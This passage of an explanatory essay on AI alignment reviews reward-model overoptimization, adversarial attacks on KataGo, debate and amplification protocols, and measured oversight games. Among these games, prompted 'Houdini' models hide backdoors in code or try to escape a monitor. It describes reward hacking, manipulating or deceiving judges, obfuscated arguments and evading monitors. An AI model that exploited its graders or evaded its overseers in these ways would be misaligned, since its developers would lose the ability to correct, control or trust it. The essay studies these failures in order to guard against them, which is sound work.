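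The optimist answered that the agent would first need a reason to think of liemonds. Its training had rewarded it for getting diamonds, so it would investigate how diamonds form or visit jewellers, and these inquiries lead to diamonds. Each success would strengthen the habits behind it. He compared the agent to someone who generates 10,000 pictures with a program that makes faces and keeps the five that a flawed face detector rates highest. Those five will probably still be faces, even if the detector would rate some meaningless pattern higher, because the program almost never produces such patterns.

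This reply works for a modest search. Choosing the best of 10,000 candidates is equivalent to halving the field about 13 times, and the agent is safe if finding a plan that fools the grader takes more selection than that. The pessimist doubted that the limits on the agent's imagination would happen to exclude exactly the plans that its values misjudge. An agent that can think of opening a restaurant or a printing shop to make money can also think of printing counterfeit notes. People also regularly extend their values to things they had not encountered when they acquired those values. For example, someone who cares about saving lives may come to favour uploading minds into computers, although that concern evolved in a world where every mind had genes.

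Both sides agreed about an agent that chooses among all possible futures h with probability proportional to e^(U(h)/T), where U is its estimate of how good a future is and T is a small number. Such an agent will almost always choose a future with a nearly maximal estimate, so its values have to withstand every possible input. The optimist thought that no competent agent would work this way, because the search is impractical and wastes effort on absurd possibilities. The pessimist replied that some efficient methods give the same result without listing every future, and that other methods would approach that result as they improved. They were arguing about hypothetical designs, and neither persuaded the other.

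The optimist is right that an agent can plan without attacking its own values, and Turner and Baker's alternative depends only on that. But the alternative does not solve the problem of liemonds. An agent that makes liemonds gets exactly what it values, so it isn't fooling itself, but its idea of a diamond is broader than its designers'. A better planner makes this fault more harmful, whether or not the agent cares about scores. Designers who replace evaluation-child with value-child no longer need a grader that withstands attack, but they still need values that remain accurate in situations nobody foresaw.

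Another commenter suggested that adversarial robustness may often be a stronger requirement than safety needs. It might be enough that very strong selection for the measure still produces a corresponding amount of the real thing, as it does when errors are light-tailed and independent of value. He added that this weaker requirement may amount to the stronger one if the measure and the real thing compete for a limited resource. Liemonds would compete with diamonds in this way if they used up material and energy that could have gone into diamonds.

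## A model trained against a reward model

Most of the planners and graders in the last section were hypothetical. But developers of language models regularly train one neural network to earn high scores from another, and researchers have measured what happens as this training continues.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a language model, which predicts text, into a useful assistant. People read pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer in each. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. They usually assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the score, so an answer that scores one point higher is chosen about 73% of the time. They then adjust the language model, which researchers call the policy at this stage, so that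 its answers score higher. The reward model is used in place of people because they could not read all the answers that this training produces.

The check from earlier applies to the policy, the reward model and the people. Training searches for a policy whose answers score highly. If that search succeeded perfectly while the reward model and the people stayed the same, the policy would give whatever answers the reward model overrates most. RLHF with a fixed reward model therefore fails the strong version, unless none of those answers could do serious harm. To meet the bounded version, developers need to know how far they can train the policy before its answers get worse.

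### The gold model and its proxies

Answering this with human judges would be expensive because it takes a great many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a policy against one proxy at a time and recorded the gold model's scores for the results.

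They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the system keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

To measure how far either method had moved from the original policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = E[log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

Here π(y) is the probability that the new policy gives answer y, π₀(y) is the probability that the original policy gives it, and the average is over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n, this comes to log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0 for a single answer and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Gao and colleagues defined the distance d as √KL and found that these curves fitted the gold score R:

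R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The original policy's average score is 0. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Near the start of the best-of-n curve, each unit of distance adds about α to the gold score, and β determines how quickly this gain shrinks.

The best-of-n curve has slope R′(d) = α − 2βd, which is zero at

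d* = α/(2β), where R(d*) = α²/(4β)

This is a maximum, since the second derivative is −2β. At twice that distance, the gold score has fallen back to 0, its value before optimization. The table shows the curve for the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Answers to choose from, n | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
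| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0.00 |

The grader's own score keeps rising past the peak, as in the earlier example of a planner drawing random plans. The reinforcement learning curve also peaks, at d* = e^(α/β − 1), and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance.

A larger proxy has a smaller β under both methods, so the gold score peaks later and at a higher value. In the made-up example, halving β moves the peak from 2.5 to 5, doubles the gold score there, and raises the best number of answers to choose from from about 1,400 to about 200 billion. A moderately better grader therefore allows a far larger search before the gold score starts to fall, but there is still a peak as long as β is above zero.

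Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The fall in the gold score also shows that the proxies' errors were not both independent of quality and light-tailed, like the mild errors in the last section. Gao and colleagues think most of the fall occurs because optimization leads to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

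Making the policy larger did not make the problem worse. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, with almost the same difference between proxy score and gold score. In these experiments, the amount of optimization compared with the quality of the proxy mattered, rather than the relative size of the two networks. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of policy, and neither could deliberately manipulate a reward model. They warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can.

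Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original policy. This limits the search but doesn't make the reward model harder to fool. In these experiments, the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original policy, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues think this result may depend on their training settings.

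### Larger models and more comparisons

The 2022 experiments used models from the GPT-3 family. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion to study how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support.

They first prove a limit in a simplified model. Suppose the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers are relevant to a given prompt. If developers have M comparisons and keep the KL divergence within K, the average gain in true reward is at most

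σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about other answers to that prompt, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The K term is similar because a divergence of K allows about as much improvement as choosing the best of e^K answers.

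Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow in line with log(pM). Optimizing more than this risks exploiting the proxy's errors, while optimizing less wastes some of the data. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n − 1, the number of answers to choose from can grow about as fast as the number of comparisons. The benefit grows much more slowly. Developers with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion to double √(log M).

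Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded each one's best gold score for n up to 8,192. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) fitted these peaks closely when the labels contained no noise, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as its square root, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the peaks grow slowly. They did not train a policy by reinforcement learning, and a model supplied the preferences, so the result may not carry over to a policy trained on human judgements.

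This is still the kind of statement the bounded version calls for, because it relates the amount of optimization to something developers can count. But it limits how much they can gain by searching, not how much harm they might do by searching too far.

### Several graders, or a new one each round

Developers could use several reward models and require an answer to score well on all of them. If each of three models overrated one answer in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would overrate only one answer in a billion. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several ways to combine reward models, such as optimizing the average score, optimizing the lowest score, marking answers down when the models disagree, or averaging the models' parameters into one model.

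However, the mistakes of different reward models are partly correlated. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that groups of reward models hold up better if their members differ from pretraining onwards than if they share a pretrained base and differ only in fine-tuning. Even the more varied groups did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members shared some failures, which a policy that searches hard enough will find.

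The other main remedy is to collect new human comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. The formula for reinforcement learning gives an idea of how much this might help. If training covers a total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, each round covers d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score. The total is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

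Its peak is k times as far out and k times as high as before. With enough sufficiently short rounds, developers could move the policy as far as they liked. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and they expected the result to fail beyond some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested retraining over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). They used small models, with a policy of 410 million parameters, proxies of 70 million or 160 million, and a gold model of 7 billion. After one round, policies with a KL divergence above about 200 had gold scores below zero. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the original model each round kept positive scores even at large divergences. The best method trained each new reward model on all the comparisons so far. But for most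 methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four with every method they tested.

Averaging the scores of successive reward models helped little with the smaller proxies. With the larger ones, using either the average or the lowest score did nearly as well as pooling all the data.

Restarting from the original model in each round was the most reliable method. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy and trained each reward model on a sample of the data, the policy never recovered from its early overoptimization, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. They trained for a fixed 6,000 steps in each round rather than stopping at the peak, so this is not a fair test of the formula. But it shows that retraining the reward model may not repair a policy that has already learned to exploit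 an earlier one.

### A main system and an exploitable helper

FAR AI's 2023 warning about flawed helpers, mentioned in the last section, applies to many alignment plans. Most of these plans use helper systems to train or check a main system, which acts in the world. In RLHF, the reward model is the helper.

The danger depends on the main system's incentive and ability to exploit the helper. The incentive is strongest when the helper provides the training signal, because fooling it then counts as success. It is weaker when the main system learns by imitating examples, or when developers use the helper only to inspect the finished system. Some pressure can remain even then. For example, developers who keep changing the training until the helper finds no problems may select a system that the helper misjudges. The main system's ability to exploit the helper depends on how much computing power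 it has and whether it knows the helper's code or only roughly how the helper works. Even a system that isn't clever can exploit the helper, because ordinary training can find the exploits for it.

FAR AI roughly rated the risk as high for training against a learned reward model and low to medium for imitation and inspection tools. It knew of no machine-learning system performing a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. It estimated a 20% chance that researchers will solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never will. It would count the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if small exploitable errors remained. These are personal estimates, but the argument also rests on experiments with the board game Go.

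### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. A helper like this ought to be hard to exploit because it is so capable, its opponents can only make legal moves, and it trained against an opponent that was trying to beat it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its parameters. It was trained only on its own moves, so that it would find KataGo's weaknesses instead of imitating its play. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching before each move. After the researchers blocked that method and trained again, the new attacker got KataGo to form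 a large ring of stones, and KataGo failed to detect that the ring was about to be captured.

The second attacker used less than 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is enough for superhuman play. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million. Human experts learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

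This attacker lost at Go even to amateurs. A helper can therefore lose to a far less capable system trained against it, if that system is good at finding the helper's weaknesses. Overall skill is a poor measure of the gap between them, so designers do better to test the two against each other, as with the planner and monitor earlier.

### Trying to harden the program

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new attackers against each. The first was training KataGo on examples of the ring attack, which its developer had already done. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then learned to defend against it. The third was a new Go program built on a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness.

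| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
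| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Training on ring positions did stop KataGo from losing to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, with 8% of the compute used for the defence, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. Searching more also helped in some cases. FAR AI's summary, *Beyond the Board* (2024), reports that one attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, but only 27% when it searched 65,536.

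Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring, a point KataGo's developer also made in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. People who know the trick can answer each variation about as easily as the last, but KataGo had to learn them separately. The attack that won 91% of games was not a variation on the ring. In that attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and the rules later forbade the move it needed.

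In all these final tests, the attacker could keep learning against a fixed defender. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one attack took little computing power. Over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. They therefore suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or updating the defender while attackers are still looking for a weakness. Developers who retrain a reward model during RLHF already update their defender this way.

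### Does any one reward model have to survive?

In the comments on FAR AI's post, one reader disagreed that RLHF needs a robust reward model. The reader argued that if developers regularly collect human judgements of the current policy's answers, an exploit will appear among those answers, people will mark it down, and the next reward model will learn from the correction. A later policy might find another weakness, and people would correct that too. Each reward model therefore only has to be right about the answers the policy is likely to give before the next update, rather than about every possible answer.

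On this view, the only consequence of a reward model being easy to fool is that people have to provide more judgements. The reader expected larger models to need fewer judgements. He also pointed out that some methods train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model to exploit.

A defender of the post agreed up to a point, but thought the extra work could be enormous. If the reward model doesn't generalize from each correction, people may have to correct nearly every exploit individually, as KataGo had to learn each variation of the ring. He expected this to get worse when developers want a policy to surpass human performance, since they would have to train it for much longer and might not collect judgements fast enough.

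They also disagreed about how much harm an exploit would do in the meantime. The reader thought that a policy that fools its reward model would usually just give useless answers, that this would happen early, and that developers would have strong commercial reasons to fix it. The defender worried that rewarding a bad answer, even briefly, might train part of the policy to work against its developers, and that later corrections might either remove that part or only teach it to hide better.

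To avoid this, the defender suggested rolling the policy back. Developers would train it against the current reward model, collect human judgements of the result, then return to the earlier policy and train it again with an improved reward model. They could repeat this until people approved of the outcome, so that the policy they kept would not have learned from the exploits. Wolf and colleagues later found that restarting from the original model worked best in their experiments, which supports this idea. However, rolling back would take longer than ordinary RLHF.

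The reader is right that RLHF doesn't need a reward model that stays reliable under unlimited optimization. His reply meets the bounded version of the demand, as long as developers can say how far the policy will move between updates and show that the reward model is reliable over that distance. Christiano's scheme similarly needed only that a model not improve much from one update to the next. Rolling the policy back also meets part of the fail-safe version, because people check for signs that the policy has moved beyond the reward model's reliable range before they let it continue.

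The reply does not meet the strong version. If the policy became arbitrarily capable between two updates, it could find the worst answer that the current reward model overrates, and the correction might come too late. More frequent updates shorten this period but don't remove the limits of the people who provide the judgements. The reader accepted that these people must be hard for the AI to fool. If a policy learns to write answers that seem right to them but aren't, they will prefer those answers, and each new reward model will learn to score such answers higher.

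## Strong AIs judged by weaker ones: debate and amplification

If people cannot assess a policy's answers by themselves, AI systems might help them. Two proposals from 2018, debate and iterated amplification, are based on this idea.

### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AIs to win a zero-sum debate against each other. Each AI answers a question, then they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things.

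Suppose the question is where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Strong debaters pick out the one line of argument that decides the matter, so the judge never hears about the beaches or the weather.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues regard as empirical. Whether debate follows the non-adversarial principle depends on the same claim, because each debater searches for statements that win. Nobody is worse off when that search succeeds if honest statements always win. But if lies sometimes win, developers have built a search for effective lies and are relying on a second search to expose them.

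Irving and colleagues support the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Alice has a winning strategy on question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ... H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, ...) = 1

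In words, she can open with a statement x₀ and, whatever Bob replies at each turn, answer so that the judge eventually accepts. With a polynomial number of turns, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long.

For example, Alice states how many primes there are among the first 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) numbers. She also states how many are in the lower half, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob picks a half whose count is wrong. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

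Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two agents argued about which digit a picture showed, by revealing pixels to a classifier that could see only a few. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### One unlimited debater, then two

The components are the two debaters and the judge. Suppose first that a dishonest debater becomes unlimited while its honest opponent and the judge stay the same. In the prime example, Bob needs to know which half Alice miscounted, so he must be able to count primes himself. If he can't, he has to guess, and his chance of guessing correctly 40 times in a row is about one in a trillion. The original design therefore fails the strong version.

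If both debaters become unlimited, Bob always knows where the error is, and the PSPACE result applies. The dishonest debater then gains nothing from its extra computing power. But a human judge, unlike H, may misunderstand a statement or give in to flattery. An unlimited liar might find a statement so persuasive that no honest reply could undo its effect. The debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge if both want something other than to win.

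A dishonest debater may be able to win without being more capable than its opponent, so debate may fail even when both debaters are copies of one model, as they often are in practice.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can tell which one is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a large number x that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime but does not reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them.

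Alice claims that x is prime. To support this, she divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor of x. Bob has run a quick primality test, so he knows that at least one of her claims about the ranges is false. To win, he must say which one, but that would require finding a factor, and neither he nor Alice knows where the factors are.

In this case the judge could run the quick test. On a question with no such test, the judge would see only a long argument in which Bob could not point to a flaw, and an honest argument would look the same. This failure can happen even when the debaters are equally capable. It occurs when both have moderate abilities and disappears when both are unlimited, so it is a failure of what Garrabrant calls robustness to scaling down. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it also arose without prompting in Barnes's earlier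 experiments.

### An honest debater against unlimited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that come much closer to the strong version. In these protocols, an honest debater with polynomial computing power can win against a dishonest one with exponentially more, or with no limit.

In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out her whole computation, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from the steps before it. An honest Bob can find such a step by doing the computation himself, and for a task of T steps his total work grows only as T log T. No amount of computing power lets Alice make a false step correct. If Alice is honest, every step is correct and Bob has no error to find. The number of human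 judgements needed therefore doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

The judge must also be able to question copies of the debaters that cannot communicate with one another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a protocol that avoids this requirement, but the judge's work then grows with the memory the task uses.

The result also extends to human judgements that vary. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study because she thinks it has a clear flaw. She must state how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If Bob objects, people look at the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them see the flaw.

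For this they need a limit on how small errors add up. If every judgement becomes more or less likely by at most δ, the probability of the final answer may change by at most Kδ, for some constant K. The number of judgements then grows like K², whatever the length of the computation. It can still be large. With the constants in their written protocol, K = 1 requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. (They also checked the theorem by computer with somewhat different constants, and they were not trying to make these small.)

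The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

1. A person with enough time could check the whole argument, so its length must be polynomial.
2. The debaters can predict very accurately what people would say about any step.
3. Human judgement may be noisy, but following it through the whole computation must lead to the right answer.
4. K must be small. In the worst case it grows in proportion to T, and the protocol then saves nothing.

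An unlimited debater could still do damage by exploiting the third assumption. When debaters propose their own solutions, Alice can choose any plan she can think of. If people reliably approve some kinds of harmful step, she can choose a plan made of those steps, and Bob can't point to any error that the judge would recognize. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether they can extend their results to a judge who is wrong about some questions. Their theorem therefore meets the strong version when one debater has more computing power than the other, but not when the debaters understand people so well that the judge can't resist them. The theorem also shows only that a winning honest strategy exists, so developers would still have to train a model that uses it.

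Doubly-efficient debate needs two debaters because the classical methods for checking a single powerful prover work only for tasks with a precise mathematical definition, which human judgement lacks. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols that use a single prover even when the task relies on human judgement, so that developers would not have to train an opponent.

### Betting on which claims are wrong

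An advantage of the original proposal is that debaters can go straight to the part that matters, which they can't do if they have to write out every step. Prover-estimator debate restores this advantage and deals with obfuscation differently. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, so he doesn't have to identify which is false. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. A person judges the last round. Alice scores in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly.

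Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, and both players know that one is false but not which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. If Alice picks one at random, it is probably true, and Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate is off by about 0.01. Because Alice can't find the flaw either, she gains almost nothing from it.

An honest prover needs an argument that doesn't depend too precisely on any of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. If a conclusion needs all four of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 4. If any three of the four are enough, ρ is 2, because at least two must be wrong for the conclusion to change. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and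 the conclusion that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4 however many studies there are.

Let d be the number of rounds after the first claim, q the number of subclaims in each, and n the length of the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on Alice's average score:

- If Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is ρ-stable, she can score at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator.
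- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some estimator holds her to P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the probability that her answer is correct and η is a small margin.

An honest Alice therefore scores higher than one who often lies, and the difference is large enough to be useful in training. In ordinary recursive debate with q subclaims per round and d rounds, if Bob has to guess which subclaim is false, he finds the flaw in about one debate in q^d. With four subclaims and ten rounds, that is about one in a million. With ρ = 2, prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after on the order of 2¹⁰ debates, or about a thousand.

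If Alice can find only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. This makes the method less useful but not less safe, since Bob can still beat a false argument. Many mathematical proofs are unstable because one wrong step ruins them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check those separately. They revised the paper in July 2026 after three of them found and corrected a mistake in an earlier version's definition of stability.

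Compared with doubly-efficient debate, the advantage in computing power has changed sides. Bob needs a circuit whose size grows like

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²

and each gate in that circuit may consult Alice's own strategy. With q = 4, d = 10 and η = 0.0001, this comes to more than 10¹⁴ times n, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem does not specify. It is an upper bound, and a real estimator might manage with far less. But Bob has to be at least roughly as capable as Alice, so if Alice alone became unlimited, the guarantee would no longer apply. Prover-estimator debate meets a bounded version of the demand in which the honest side must be somewhat ahead.

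The proof also constructs Bob by a procedure that nobody can run, because each step requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training still has to find one. The guarantee concerns averages over many questions, so Alice could still win with a wrong answer to a rare but very important question.

### What happens at a measured gap

The theorems say little about how a given weak overseer would do against a given strong AI. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this. They had language models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to get past a "Guard", and they used the Elo system from chess to rate each model in both roles. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

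p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

so a Guard whose rating in the game is 400 points lower wins one time in eleven.

They compared these ratings with each model's general Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. This measures both how much more capable the Houdini is in general and how much that helps it in a particular game. They expected skill at a game to stay flat up to some level of general ability, then rise in a straight line, then level off.

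In Mafia, one secret killer tries to avoid being discovered by five villagers, the Guards. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the Guard is the judge. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program that must still pass its tests, and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape from its monitor over five simulated months, while another model narrates what happens.

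| Game | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated oversight success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guards | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guards (Houdinis hardly improve) | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdinis | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards (Houdinis hardly improve) | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so the figure for Debate is much less reassuring than it looks. Still, more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge on the main set of questions, which is encouraging for debate. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis were mostly better at writing working backdoors, but they were no better at hiding them.

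These rates already assume the best available chain of overseers, and they fall further as the gap grows. They are also extrapolations, because Engels and colleagues played only single games, fitted lines to the results and calculated what a chain would achieve. The Houdinis misbehaved because they were prompted to, and talking about an escape in a story is much easier than escaping. The rates are therefore more useful for working out how to test the bounded version than for estimating the risk from any real system. A designer can now state a gap and a probability of failure, but at 400 points the probability is far too high for anything that matters.

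### Chains of overseers

In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Dividing a gap of Δ in general capability into n steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed.

Suppose a Guard has an advantage of A points over a Houdini of the same general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The whole chain then succeeds with probability

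p(n) = [1/(1 + 10^((Δ/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

The table shows this for a gap of 1,200 points.

| Steps in the chain | Guards have an 800-point advantage | Guards have no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 75.1% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 82.3% | 0.03% |
| 7 | 83.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 82.1% | 0.002% |

When the task favours the Guard, a chain can turn near-certain failure into probable success. Engels and colleagues show that the best number of steps approaches Δ × ln(10)/400 as the Guard's advantage grows, which is about seven here. If the task favours neither side, a chain makes things worse, because the Guard is more likely than not to lose each step. Developers would therefore need to know that the task favours the Guard before relying on a chain.

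Even the best chain in the table fails about one time in six. If developers had to run such a chain four times, and one failure meant losing control for good, they would have less than an even chance of succeeding. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, but in a real chain, an overseer that failed at one step might become the trusted model at the next and let every later failure through.

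### Building the overseer out of the model

Iterated amplification also proceeds in small steps, but the overseer is a team that includes copies of the model it trains. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe a team in which a person, H, breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives each to a copy of the current model, X, and combines the answers. They call this team Amplify^H(X) and train X to predict the team's answers. Copies of the improved X then form a new team with H, and the process repeats.

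At first X answers at random, so the team is no better than the person alone. Once X has learned to answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those too. If the person asks X five subquestions each time and X learns perfectly, X does the work of a hierarchy of 19,531 people after seven rounds (1 + 5 + 25 + ... + 5⁶).

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. A hand-written program replaced the person. Models trained this way learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show whether people can break up real problems, which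 are much messier.

Amplification has an appealing answer to the problem of relative scale. The team consists of several copies of X and a person who coordinates them, so it should always be somewhat more capable than X and therefore able to check X as well as teach it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the team inspects the model during training.

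The argument for safety is by induction. The person is trustworthy, a team of trustworthy members is trustworthy, and a model that learns to imitate such a team is trustworthy too, so it can join the next team. If X suddenly became arbitrarily capable, the team overseeing it would still consist of copies of the earlier X, and the induction would fail. Yudkowsky had doubts about the induction even when every step is small.

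### Can trustworthy parts make an untrustworthy whole?

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky published his objections together with Christiano's replies. He first questioned whether a team must be good if its members are. Many good people could operate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, by writing symbols on paper according to fixed rules. Their goodness would not affect what the machine does, because none of them would know what it is computing. Yudkowsky called such an organization a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language.

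He challenged Christiano to explain how people who each work for a single day, starting with arithmetic and getting as far as algebra, could invent a calculus-based technique for training neural networks. He thought they could only do this by operating a larger intelligence that they did not understand. If that intelligence searched for outputs that its members would approve of, he expected it to find ways to manipulate them.

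Christiano agreed that a team of aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, and that his scheme would fail if its agents did so. But he denied assuming that a system of aligned parts must be aligned. He argued that misalignment results from particular optimization pressures, so designers should start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimization and combine them in a way that adds none. When a critic in the comments insisted that such pressure always exists, Christiano answered that he aimed to remove it but did not claim to have done so. He listed several sources of it, including competition between people and the selection of ideas for how well they spread.

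Both men wanted a system that never starts a search for something harmful. They disagreed about whether a team can think through hard problems by breaking them into pieces small enough for its members to understand.

Participants in the comments discussed how small the pieces could be. A sceptic thought it plausible that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. He was much more doubtful about a trillion scientists working for ten minutes each, because no one could learn enough in that time to build on the others' work, and they would become "human transistors". A defender replied that a group can divide up a theory as well as the work of applying it, with one member responsible for each part. He admitted that some skills may exist only in a person's trained intuition, and that a team would have to relearn those from scratch.

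The defender expected that within a year or two there would be good demonstrations that people can break up such tasks. When asked two years later, he said they had not appeared. He was happy with the work on easier questions but admitted progress had been much slower than he had hoped. This counts only moderately against the scheme, because slow progress doesn't show that the task is impossible.

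### Imitation and hidden side effects

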